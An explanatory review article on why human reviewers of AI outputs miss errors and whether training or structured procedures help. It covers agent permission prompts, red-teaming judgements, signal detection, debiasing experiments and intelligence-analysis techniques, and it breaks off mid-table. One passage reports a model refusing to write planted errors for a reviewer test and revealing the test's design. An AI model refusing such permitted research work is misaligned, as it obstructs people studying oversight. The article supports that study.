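# Training Reviewers or Structuring the Review: What Makes Human Judgements of AI Outputs More Reliable

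## What reviewers of AI outputs do and how their judgements fail

In human review of AI outputs, a person examines what an AI system has produced or proposes to do before anyone relies on it. The reviewer may approve, rate, correct or reject the output. The term covers a programmer reading machine-written code, a lawyer checking a brief that a chatbot drafted, a contractor scoring answers for a model's developer, and a tester deciding whether an attack on a model worked. Companies count on reviewers as a safeguard, and developers use their judgements to train and test models. But reviewers miss errors, and they do so in ways regular enough to study.

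In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list excessive reliance on AI among the risks to human autonomy and conclude that evidence of it in work with generative AI has accumulated since the start of 2025. They add that its extent seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. In one experiment they cite, with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when correcting took extra effort.

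### Four reviewing jobs

A coding agent is an AI model that runs commands and edits files on a user's machine. It asks for permission before some of these actions. The user needs to judge what a command will do, but the text of the command may not show this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt for "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation step but runs whatever code the script contains.

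Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people review permission prompts from its agent, Claude Code. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for an automated check that now replaces most of these prompts, and the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. Still, users of the real product approve 97% of its permission prompts.

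A factual answer seems easier to check because the reviewer can look things up, but errors get through when nobody does. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, recall the lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had invented. A reviewer who only confirms that a source exists can also miss an error. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, has students judge separately whether a cited paper exists and whether it supports the claim, because a chatbot can cite a real paper for a statement it does not support.

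Automated tests catch only some of the problems in AI-written code. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers (the people who decide what goes into an open-source project) to review 296 patches written by models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, because the code was poor in style, broke something else or failed to fix the problem. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said it was hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the volume. Developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code were little more careful about agents' actions. Of these developers, 61% often approved some type of action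 without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference well within chance. These are self-reports, and people probably overstate how careful they are.

The fourth job is deciding whether red-teaming, a deliberate attempt to make an AI system fail, has succeeded. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that responds to a request for fake news with a joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and a note that the story is false. The model complied, but its answer could not plausibly harm anyone. For weapons and hacking, Wan and colleagues counted any answer that supplied the steps as a success, even if the steps would not work; for fake news, they required plausible harm. The written rules did not settle every case, because annotators know some subjects better than others. An annotator who can program can tell whether a snippet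 of code would run, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country.

### Three biases, and noise

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. It can lead a developer to act on an agent's bad advice, or to overlook a bug because the agent did not mention it. Experimenters usually measure the first kind of error. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people made an identification, saw an AI recommendation that contradicted it, and could then switch. A switch to a wrong recommendation counted as automation bias. The rate was 9.0% in a sample of the general public and 3.9% among cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets were not correspondingly more willing to follow the AI when it was right. Reluctance to follow correct advice is also an error, known as algorithm aversion.

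Ibrahim and colleagues use the related term "over-reliance" for an action, such as accepting a wrong answer, whatever the person was thinking. Its causes include automation bias and deadlines.

Researchers disagree about how far the laboratory findings apply to professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four negative studies tested experts on tasks from their own work. Many of the positive studies used paid online workers, who judged matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The few positive studies that matched experts to their own tasks found much weaker effects. Some apparent automation bias may therefore be lack of effort, which could also explain part of Anthropic's result. The same problem could still affect reviewers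 at work, since someone facing the two-hundredth permission prompt of the day may not be making much effort either.

Anchoring is the tendency for a person's estimate to move towards the first value they see. Suppose a pathologist would estimate that 30% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, but sees the software's figure of 60% first and settles on 45%. The pathologist has not accepted the software's answer and may feel independent of it. A common measure of automation bias, which *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) takes from an earlier review, counts the cases where wrong advice overturns a correct human judgement. That count could easily miss a shift from 30% to 45%.

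Confirmation bias is the habit of seeking and interpreting evidence in ways that support what one already believes. A reviewer who thinks a patch fixes the bug will test the cases where it should work and skip unusual inputs. A red-teamer who expects the model to break will read an ambiguous reply as a success. Chatbots worsen this bias by agreeing with their users. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people are especially likely to accept an answer as accurate when it matches their existing beliefs.

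All three are biases because the errors tend to go in one direction. Noise is variation between judgements of the same output, whether by two reviewers or by one reviewer at different times. Averaging several people's judgements reduces noise but not a bias they all share, so the right remedy depends on the kind of error.

In practice, noise and bias are hard to separate. METR mixed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged in with the AI patches, and didn't tell the maintainers which were which. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the human patches. They also rated the average one as 90% of the way to acceptable, so much of the disagreement seems to concern finishing touches. METR treats the shortfall as noise and divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches are accepted 34% of the time scores 50%. But no two maintainers reviewed the same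 patch, so the study can't measure how much they disagree with each other. Part of the shortfall is bias if today's maintainers are all a little stricter than their predecessors, or if they all lacked the automated checks they normally have.

### Agreement is not accuracy

In ordinary speech, a reliable reviewer is one who is usually right, but reliability has a narrower meaning in measurement theory. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) sets out classical test theory for tests of how well people work with AI. The theory treats a score X as the sum of a "true score" T and an error E, and defines reliability as the variance of T divided by the variance of X. If scores across a batch of outputs have a variance of 4, and 3 of that comes from stable differences between the outputs, reliability is 0.75.

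The "true score", T, is the average that would result from measuring the same thing repeatedly, and it can be wrong. If every reviewer scores confident prose two points too high, that error becomes part of T, and reliability stays high.

For accept-or-reject judgements the usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

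Kappa's correction for chance agreement is needed because faults are often rare. Two reviewers who each reject 5% of outputs at random will agree about 90% of the time, but their kappa will be zero. A high kappa rules out this kind of chance agreement, but the reviewers may still be wrong. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a comparison of how well models resist attack, two people independently labelled a fifth of a sample of attempts to get dangerous technical help from models. They reached a kappa of 0.80, which is good. Neither was a specialist in biology, chemistry or the other fields involved, and for the most technical requests they had to judge only whether a reply was specific and consistent enough for a specialist to assess. Their agreement shows that they applied the labelling rule in the same way, but not whether the instructions in the replies would have worked.

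Checking whether reviewers are right requires outputs whose correct verdict is already known, and establishing that verdict requires a standard for what counts as faulty. This standard is often missing. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) concludes that it makes no sense to speak of a judge's accuracy without a worked-out criterion. The same problem arises with fairness. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) point out in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that somebody must choose a standard of fairness before anyone can detect a breach of it.

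Where a standard exists, the neatest way to get known answers is to plant errors. Lavinda starts from a verified case and changes exactly one fact, so the sound and faulty versions are otherwise identical. Each verdict is then a correct or incorrect acceptance, or a correct or incorrect rejection. Lavinda tried the method on a chatbot acting as judge, but it does not depend on the judge being a chatbot. Peh and colleagues plant errors in AI drafts that people must check. They first told the model to write the falsehoods itself, but it refused, sometimes with an explanation that revealed the plan to plant errors. They now use code to insert the errors after the model has replied, copying types that are common in machine-written summaries, such as a claim the source does not contain. However, planted errors may be easier to see than the ones a model makes unprompted, and people who know they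 are being tested may look harder.

### Misses, false alarms and the response threshold

A miss is a faulty output that the reviewer accepts, and a false alarm is a sound output that the reviewer rejects. Psychologists developed signal detection theory to study perception, and Langer and colleagues apply it to the oversight of AI. The theory uses both kinds of error to separate how well a reviewer can tell faulty outputs from sound ones from how readily they reject outputs in general.

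Imagine that every output gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness. Impressions from sound outputs form a bell curve, and impressions from faulty ones form a second curve of the same width, further up the scale. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The response threshold is the point on the scale above which the reviewer rejects. The formula is

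d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where the hit rate is the share of faulty outputs the reviewer rejects, and z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve (z of 50% is 0, and z of 84% is about 1).

Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are faulty. Reviewer A catches 60% of the faulty ones and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones, so d′ = 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5. Reviewer B has the same d′ but a lower threshold for rejecting outputs. B catches 80% of the faulty ones, which at that d′ means wrongly rejecting about 24% of the sound ones.

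| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs caught (of 50) | 30 | 40 |
| Faulty outputs missed | 20 | 10 |
| Sound outputs rejected (of 950) | 95 | about 232 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | about 1.5 | about 1.5 |
| Outputs judged correctly | 88.5% | about 76% |

B is no better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones, although the first row alone makes B look like the better reviewer. B catches ten more faulty outputs but also raises about 137 more false alarms. A reviewer who had really improved might catch 80% of faulty outputs while still rejecting only 10% of sound ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.1. The last row is misleading in the opposite direction, because a reviewer who approved everything would be right 95% of the time.

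A training course, checklist or warning label can lead reviewers to catch more errors merely by making them more suspicious. Counting only the errors caught cannot show whether reviewers have become better at telling errors from correct statements. Peh and colleagues guard against this by placing true but surprising statements beside the planted errors and lowering people's scores for changing them.

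More suspicion can still be the right policy. The best threshold depends on how rare faults are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the example, sound outputs outnumber faulty ones by 19 to 1. Under the formula that Peh and colleagues give, A's threshold is then best if a miss is roughly nine times as bad as a false alarm, and B's if it is about 21 times as bad. B's threshold looks sensible for a command that could delete a production database, but applying it to untidy code would bring work to a halt.

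The threshold also distorts any count of failures based on reviewers' verdicts. In the example, the true fault rate is 5%, but A would report 12.5% and B about 27% from identical outputs. *Comparison requires valid measurement* makes this point about red-teaming, where two systems with the same true rate of successful attacks can have expected scores of 46% and 60% if the judge's hit and false-alarm rates differ between them.

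Anthropic reports how many testers in its experiment refused the dangerous command but not how many harmless commands they refused, so we can't tell how well they distinguished the two. If they wrongly refused 3% of harmless commands, which is about the overall refusal rate in ordinary use, their d′ was around 0.8. If they refused 10%, it was around 0.2, hardly better than guessing. It is also unclear why refusals of the dangerous command fell from 17% to 5% over a session. Tired testers may have stopped being able to see the danger, or they may have got into the habit of saying yes.

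Those two explanations need different fixes. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a person can miss a fault because the interface hides the cue or shows it too briefly, or because of gaps in attention, motivation or training. Changing the threshold will not help a reviewer who never noticed the cue.

There are three competing ways to make reviewers' judgements more reliable. The first is to train reviewers, through instruction or practice, to be less prone to these biases wherever they work. The second is to structure the review with written steps, checklists or forced pauses, which make a careful judgement more likely whoever the reviewer is. The third is to combine several independent judgements, in the hope that one reviewer will catch what another missed.

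## The case for training reviewers to resist bias

The main attraction of training people against bias, or debiasing training, is that reviewers can apply it to different kinds of output. A reviewer who has learned to look for evidence against a first impression can do so when checking database code or the citations in a legal brief, and with kinds of output that nobody had seen when the training took place. A checklist for database code, by contrast, is no use to someone checking citations. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, argue that debiasing training suits situations where nobody has introduced, or can introduce, other remedies such as incentives or redesigned choices.

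Training is also cheap. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, point out that a course costs money to produce, but that each extra trainee then adds very little to the cost. A company can train its reviewers without changing the software they use. However, Morewedge and colleagues recommend training alongside better incentives and clearer presentation of choices, not as a replacement for them.

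For decades, the evidence on whether training reduces bias was discouraging. Trained people improved on the kind of problem they had studied but often not on others. Professional skill could also be narrow. Weather forecasters, for example, judge the chance of rain well but are overconfident about general knowledge. Daniel Kahneman, one of the founders of research on cognitive bias, thought training could at best teach people to reason carefully when something prompted them to. *Rewiring decision-making* (Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti, 2024) quotes a 2018 interview in which he said that, unfortunately, "the world doesn't provide cues". On this view, a reviewer could understand confirmation bias and still never think of it while approving a command.

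### How training is supposed to work

Recent courses draw on four methods that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff set out in 1982. A trainer can make people aware of a bias by naming it and explaining which way it skews their judgements, and can give them practice in resisting it through feedback on their own errors and coaching in how to avoid them.

Being aware of bias may not be enough to resist it, because people can't see their own biases at work. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who feels that nuclear power plants are unsafe. The person notices the feeling but not the associations that produced it. People who look inward for signs of bias therefore tend to find none and conclude that they are less biased than others, which psychologists call the bias blind spot.

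Training therefore usually teaches reviewers something to do instead of trusting their first answer. A common strategy is "consider the opposite", in which people ask what they would expect to see if they were wrong, and then look for it. For example, a reviewer who thinks a patch works would try the inputs most likely to break it.

Sellier and colleagues describe an exercise in which a baker replaces three of the usual ingredients with margarine, honey and brown flour, and the cake turns out well. The trainee learns to test whether the honey was responsible by putting the sugar back and keeping the other two changes. The same reasoning works when a coding agent changes three settings, the program starts running, and the agent credits one of the changes. The reviewer should undo only that change and see whether the program still runs.

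Feedback is harder to get at work than in a course. A reviewer who approves a faulty output may never hear about it. According to a comment in a University of Queensland announcement (2025) about research on debiasing in education, people tend to remember only the times they were correct, and could become more accurate with proper feedback.

### A game and a video

Morewedge and colleagues compared a video and a detective game as training against bias in two experiments funded by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Participants took a bias test, then either watched the video (about 30 minutes) or played the game (about an hour). They took a second version of the test immediately afterwards and a third online weeks later. The video defined three biases, showed acted examples and suggested strategies for reducing bias. Players of the game made decisions that brought out the same biases,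 learned how biased they had been, and did practice problems with immediate feedback.

The first experiment covered the bias blind spot, confirmation bias and the fundamental attribution error (explaining people's behaviour by their character when circumstances are responsible). In the laboratory, 160 people played the game and 83 watched the video. After eight weeks, 130 of the players and 66 of the viewers completed the follow-up.

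The second experiment covered anchoring, representativeness (judging how likely something is by how typical it looks) and social projection (assuming that others share one's own thoughts and feelings). It had 156 players and 82 viewers, and 126 of the players and 66 of the viewers completed the follow-up after twelve weeks.

The game cut overall bias scores by 46% in the first experiment and 32% in the second. At follow-up, the reductions were still 35% and 24%. The video cut them by 19% and 26% at first, and by 20% and 19% at follow-up. The table shows the results for each bias as an effect size, d, which is the average fall measured in standard deviations.

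| Bias | Game, at once | Game, follow-up | Video, at once | Video, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias blind spot | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Fundamental attribution error | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Representativeness | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |
| Social projection | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |

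Anchoring and confirmation bias matter most for people reviewing AI outputs. The game's effect on confirmation bias fell by almost half in eight weeks but was still about twice the video's. The game was no better than the video at reducing anchoring. Neither experiment tested automation bias.

The experiments also show that recognising a bias is different from avoiding it. In the first experiment, the video raised people's scores on a test of recognising the three biases from 35 to 69 out of 100. The game raised them only from 36 to 59, yet its players became less biased than the viewers. The second experiment showed the same pattern overall. Practice could explain the game's advantage, but the game also took twice as long and taught rules of logic and statistics that the video left out.

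The game taught three kinds of confirmation-bias problem, and the test covered those and three more. Players improved on the untaught kinds by 0.79 standard deviations immediately after playing and by 0.65 after eight weeks, so they had not simply memorised solutions. Their gain on the kinds they had practised shrank from 0.78 to 0.24 over the same period.

The main weakness is that the experiments had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test for the second or third time. The game and the video can still be compared, since both groups took the same tests, but the size of either effect is uncertain.

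### An unannounced test

Answering Kahneman's objection requires a test that people don't connect with their training. Sellier and colleagues ran one at HEC Paris, a business school, using the first of the two games. The school offered the game to graduate students as free training in managerial decisions, and students booked sessions over a 20-day period. Each class also had to solve a business case, which the syllabus didn't mention and different staff ran. Students who had played the game before the case counted as trained, and the others as untrained. After leaving out anyone who might have known the case, the researchers had 290 students, 182 of them trained.

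The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Each student led a motor-racing team and had to decide whether to enter a race on a cold day. The story and the prize money favoured racing. One graph, which looked inconclusive, showed the temperatures at which the team's engine had failed. A second graph showed the temperatures of races without a failure. Only a student who compared the two graphs could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold. A student looking for reasons to race could easily stop at the first graph.

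Among untrained students, 72.2% wrongly chose to race, compared with 58.8% of trained students. Trained students were therefore 19% less likely to make the wrong choice (a drop of 13.4 percentage points from 72.2%). The current journal abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* gives this figure, but an earlier typeset version, the accepted manuscript (*Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, 2019) and the researchers' 2024 article give 29%. The correct figure is 19%, and 29% looks like a slip, because every version that reports group results gives the same two percentages, which cannot produce 29%.

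Students chose their own sessions, so the keener or more careful ones may have trained first. Trained students did score higher on a short test of the tendency to question intuitive answers, but the effect of training remained when Sellier and colleagues adjusted for this score, grades and work experience.

The timetable creates another problem. Fifty-seven students took the case at least 43 days after training, when all the sessions were over. Their classmates had either trained too or missed their session, so most of the untrained students they were compared with must have been in other classes. Comparing the 50 students who trained within a day of the case, before or after, best addresses both problems. Half of those who had already trained chose to race, compared with 85.7% of those who had not. The group is small, but if the effect came only from differences between early and late trainees,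 it should have shrunk in this comparison, and it didn't.

Among students who trained 43 to 52 days before the case, 63.2% chose to race, compared with 56.8% of those who trained up to 11 days before. The difference could be due to chance, but the groups were too small to rule out some fading of the training's effect. Other research examines how long such effects last, including the systematic review by Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, and a trial with AI-trained physicians is relevant to whether training transfers to real work.

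It is less clear what the students had learned. Racing was the wrong answer for everyone, so a student who had only become more cautious would look like a better judge. Sellier and colleagues considered this and found that trained students were less confident in their decisions, though adjusting for confidence left most of the effect in place. But a student's confidence in a decision is different from their readiness to withdraw. Measuring a change in that readiness would have required a second case in which racing was right, to see whether trained students wrongly withdrew from that one too.

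In their written reasons, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07), but not clearly more arguments against it. They also made no more use of temperature, the clue that settles the case. Sellier and colleagues take this to mean that both groups read the case equally carefully. It could also mean that training made students less eager to race without helping them understand the graphs.

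### The average effect across trials

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials of debiasing training in education, with 10,941 participants. The meta-analysis pooled 160 results from 41 of these trials, all measuring how likely people were to commit a bias. The average effect was g = 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). Hedges' g is the difference between the trained and untrained averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

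If people's scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.26 means that the average trained person scores higher than about 60% of untrained people. On a problem that half of untrained people get wrong, about 40% of trained people would still get it wrong, with a range of about 35% to 44% across the confidence interval. This is a worthwhile improvement for a short course, but most of the errors would remain.

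The HEC Paris result is equivalent to roughly a third of a standard deviation, which is within that interval. The much larger effects in the game and video experiments are not comparable, because those experiments compared people's scores with their own earlier ones.

Even 0.26 may be too high. Swaryandini and colleagues judged every study to have an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning flaws in its conduct or reporting could have distorted the result. They also found some risk of publication bias, where studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. Most of the evidence concerns the tasks the training targeted, and they say it's still uncertain whether the training improves real decisions. Representativeness was among the biases that seemed hard to overcome, although it fell the most in the experiments by Morewedge and colleagues. The missing control group may explain part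 of this difference.

Most reviewers who matter are professionals rather than students. Heerma van Voss and colleagues trained analysts who prepare a European country's national risk assessment, which covers threats such as floods, terrorism and nuclear accidents. The session lasted about 40 minutes and combined a lecture on bias with a group exercise using the same motor-racing case. Confirmation bias fell by a similar amount in the 56 analysts who gave usable answers and in 116 master's students, although the analysts started out less biased on both general and risk-related problems. After training, the analysts still gave the biased answer to more than a third of the questions. This study also had no untrained group and tested people immediately after training.

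The same experiment gives another reason to doubt that awareness is what helps. Participants became a little more willing to admit that they might be biased, but how much this bias blind spot shrank was essentially unrelated to how much their confirmation bias fell. Some of the question sets were not very consistent measures, though, so the experiment could easily have missed a weak relationship.

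### Teaching a specific skill

Training can also teach a method that produces better answers, with little or no discussion of bias. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) complains that analysts often hear advice such as "beware of overconfidence" but don't learn how to check their own judgements. He taught 43 trainees at a Canadian military intelligence school to combine probabilities using a diagram called a frequency tree.

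His paper uses breast-cancer screening to illustrate the problem. Suppose 1% of the women screened have cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers but gives a positive result to 9.6% of healthy women. In an early study, 95 of 100 doctors put the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer about ten times too high. A frequency tree replaces the percentages with counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. The other 990 are healthy, and about 95 of them test positive. So 8 of the 103 women with positive results, or just under 8%, have cancer.

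This is Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, expressed as counts. In the earlier example, Reviewer B rejected 40 faulty outputs and about 232 sound ones. If all we know about an output is that B rejected it, the chance that it is faulty is therefore only about 15%.

Mandel's trainees solved eight problems before the lesson and eight after it. For each, they estimated the chances that a mystery person belonged to group A and to group B, then chose a group. The two chances should add up to 100%, and the share of trainees whose estimates always did rose from 54% to 83%. The share who always chose the group they had rated more likely rose from 53% to 83%, although the lesson had not covered choosing a group. Their estimates also became more accurate.

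Mandel tested the trainees immediately and had no untrained group. His problems also made the two categories equally common, so they didn't test whether trainees could cope when one category is rare, which is the difficulty for a reviewer when few outputs are faulty. Earlier experiments by Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer, which Mandel cites, give better evidence on whether the gains last. People who learned to use frequency trees or similar diagrams performed as well five weeks to three months later as they had at first, while people who learned the formula had lost much of their gain.

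A clear advantage of skill training is that a trainer can mark the answers right or wrong. But it lacks some of the breadth that makes training attractive. For example, a frequency tree helps a reviewer decide how seriously to take a warning from an automated checker, but it doesn't help them notice that a summary has left out an important exception.

### Awareness as a legal duty

The European Union's AI Act relies on reviewers' awareness of bias. Its Article 14 requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in education, hiring and credit scoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a system's provider must enable the people overseeing it "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December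 2027* that a 2026 amendment postponed the deadline for one large class of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 but left the oversight duties unchanged.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that providers may treat the rule as a duty to display a notice. They reject that reading because Article 14 also says that people must be able to oversee the system effectively. The training experiments support their concern. A notice would offer even less than the video in the first experiment, which explained confirmation bias at length, with examples and strategies, and had only a small effect on it after eight weeks.

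The duty also falls only on providers, who control the interface and the instructions. The organisations that use the system, which the Act calls deployers, can also address the problem because they control workload, staffing and most training. Article 26 obliges deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence and training but doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts could and should interpret the article to cover awareness of the bias.

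Enforcement would be difficult in either case. A single wrong approval can't show that an overseer was biased, since anyone can make a mistake. Showing bias requires a series of decisions and an agreed right answer for each, and questions of fairness may not have one. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who might check timestamps to see whether overseers spent long enough on their decisions to have paid attention.

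Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier think this focus could push providers towards making overseers too suspicious, for instance by having a system present its own results as doubtful. Overseers would then reject more outputs that are sound, which would hurt the deployer and sometimes the people affected by the decision. They suggest the emphasis may be deliberate, if legislators would rather have a person wrongly overrule a machine than wrongly follow it.

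Because Parliament and the member states are unlikely to rewrite Article 14 soon, Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI. The standards would then cover other biases and, ideally, bind deployers as well as providers. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the best safeguard, but they doubt that European legislators would require anything so expensive for every high-risk system.

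## The case for building structure into the review

The case for structure starts from Kahneman's objection that nothing prompts people to use their training. Learning about bias may even make them overconfident. According to Scientific American's *The Bias Within The Bias*, readers often finish popular books on decision-making wrongly convinced that they will make better decisions.

A required step doesn't depend on the reviewer noticing anything. Suppose a coding agent asks to run a command, and the approval button stays inactive until the user types which files the command will change. Even users who are tired or sure the command is harmless have to answer. The answer also leaves a record, so if the command destroys something, a colleague can see whether the user misread it or never looked.

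Experts need such steps too. In his foreword to Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's analysis directorate in the 1990s, says that experts fall into the same traps as everyone else and that their confidence can make the results worse. He recalls forecasts that were logically sound and almost unanimously supported but badly wrong because one plausible premise was false. A senior engineer who is wrongly certain that only one program uses a function could approve a faulty patch in the same way.

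The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) offers some support from research on experts, who beat novices when a task provides clear cues but do no better when the cues are ambiguous, as they often are in intelligence work. The council lists this lack of structure as one cause of overconfidence. However, the finding concerns tasks that come with clear cues, and writing a list of steps for a vague problem does not make its cues clearer.

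### Changing the person or changing the decision

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions*, Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti (2024) call the two approaches "debiasing" and "choice architecture". Debiasing uses measures such as training, warnings and feedback to change how the decision-maker thinks. Choice architecture changes the decision itself, or how information is presented, so that people choose better without extra effort.

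Their review covers 100 experiments published between 1986 and 2022: 32 tested debiasing, 62 tested choice architecture and six tested "dual" measures that combine the two. Both approaches reduced biases of every type in the review. But no experiment compared debiasing directly with choice architecture, so the review can't show which works better. It also included only journals of above-average influence, which may favour studies that found an effect.

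Choice architecture has a stronger record than debiasing outside the laboratory. Researchers ran 22 of the 62 choice architecture experiments in the field, compared with five of the 32 on debiasing, and the choice architecture experiments had about ten times as many participants on average.

This evidence applies only partly to reviewing AI outputs. Choice architecture needs a designer who already knows which option is better and can make it easier to choose. A company can do this for some actions, such as by making refusal the default for any command that deletes a database. For most outputs, though, nobody knows in advance whether to accept or reject them, which is why they need review.

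The designer can still require the reviewer to think in a certain way. Fasolo and colleagues class "consider the opposite" as debiasing, since the person does the mental work, but the designer can put the question on the review form. Reviewers then don't have to remember to look for contrary evidence, as they would after a training course.

### From the CIA to the analytic standards

Intelligence agencies have tried structured judgement on a large scale, using written procedures they call structured analytic techniques. Like reviewers of AI outputs, intelligence analysts judge claims that may be false, and they may not find out whether they were right.

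Many of these techniques go back to Richards Heuer, a CIA officer who explained research in cognitive psychology to the agency's analysts in articles written between 1978 and 1986, which his 1999 book collects. Heuer wanted analysts to examine how they reached their judgements as well as the judgements themselves. MacEachin concludes from Heuer's work that people cannot get rid of mental traps, so analysts must learn to recognise them and develop procedures to offset them. This view leaves plenty of room for training, but much of that training consists of learning procedures.

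The CIA had already tried strict review without written procedures, as the veteran analyst Jack Davis describes in his introduction to the book. From 1982 to 1986 Robert Gates, then head of analysis, personally reviewed almost every major paper before publication, a practice his successors dropped. He sent many papers back for poor evidence or unclear reasoning. Analysts and their managers took more care, partly because their careers were at stake, but they had no guidelines for meeting his standards and wasted a good deal of effort guessing.

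MacEachin became head of analysis in 1993 and read many of the directorate's published papers. He found that roughly a third of those meant to help policymakers had no discernible argument for their conclusions and another third had a flawed one. He introduced "linchpin analysis", which requires analysts to state the assumptions a forecast depends on. Nearly all the directorate's analysts and managers took a course on the new standards in 1996 and 1997.

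US agencies then came under outside pressure for failing to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001 and for wrongly judging that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. *Continuous Learning in the DI* (2004), an internal CIA review, quotes the head of analysis urging staff to learn from mistakes together and to use "contrarian analyses". In December 2004, Congress passed the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act*.

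Section 1017 of this law requires a process to ensure that agencies conduct "alternative analysis" of their conclusions "as appropriate". It doesn't name any technique, although people often describe the law as having made structured techniques compulsory. The law also calls this analysis "red-team analysis", which here means challenging a report's conclusions rather than attacking an AI system. Section 1019 creates a separate check on finished reports, including whether they distinguish evidence from the analyst's assumptions. Whoever is responsible for this check may not help produce the reports.

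Harvard's Belfer Center (2024) traces the agencies' common analytic standards to this law. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) established the standards in 2007 and approved revisions in 2015 and 2023, according to its *IC Analytic Standards*. In *ICD 203*, the directive that contains them, ODNI tells analysts to use "reasoning techniques and practical mechanisms that reveal and mitigate bias".

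Congress has since required agencies to run a separate course on the standards every year, under a 2022 law reproduced in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*. The requirement expires in December 2027. American policy therefore combines training with structure, although the training covers the standards rather than bias in general.

The techniques also spread to other NATO countries. *Teaching Structured Analytic Techniques across Nations* (Borg and Gustafson, 2025) found that agencies teach and apply them differently. Americans tend to treat each technique as a separate tool, while Europeans are more likely to teach them as parts of one research method. Borg and Gustafson think studies that ignore these differences give a distorted picture of how well the techniques work.

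### What each procedure makes a reviewer do

The CIA handbook *A Tradecraft Primer* presents structured analytic techniques as a response to complex problems, incomplete information and the limits of the human mind. It divides them into three families, which Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) summarise in the RAND report *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*. Diagnostic techniques make assumptions and arguments easier to see, contrarian techniques challenge the prevailing view, and imaginative techniques encourage new perspectives and alternative scenarios.

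The first four procedures in the table below closely resemble some of these techniques. The other three control what the reviewer looks at and in what order.

| Procedure | What the reviewer does | Bias it targets | Example with an AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| List assumptions | Writes down what must be true for the output to be right, then checks it | Confirmation bias | A patch works only if the customer list is never empty, so the reviewer finds out whether it can be |
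| Compare explanations | Tests the evidence against several explanations | Settling on the first plausible explanation | An agent blames a crash on low memory, and the reviewer checks whether a network fault fits the logs equally well |
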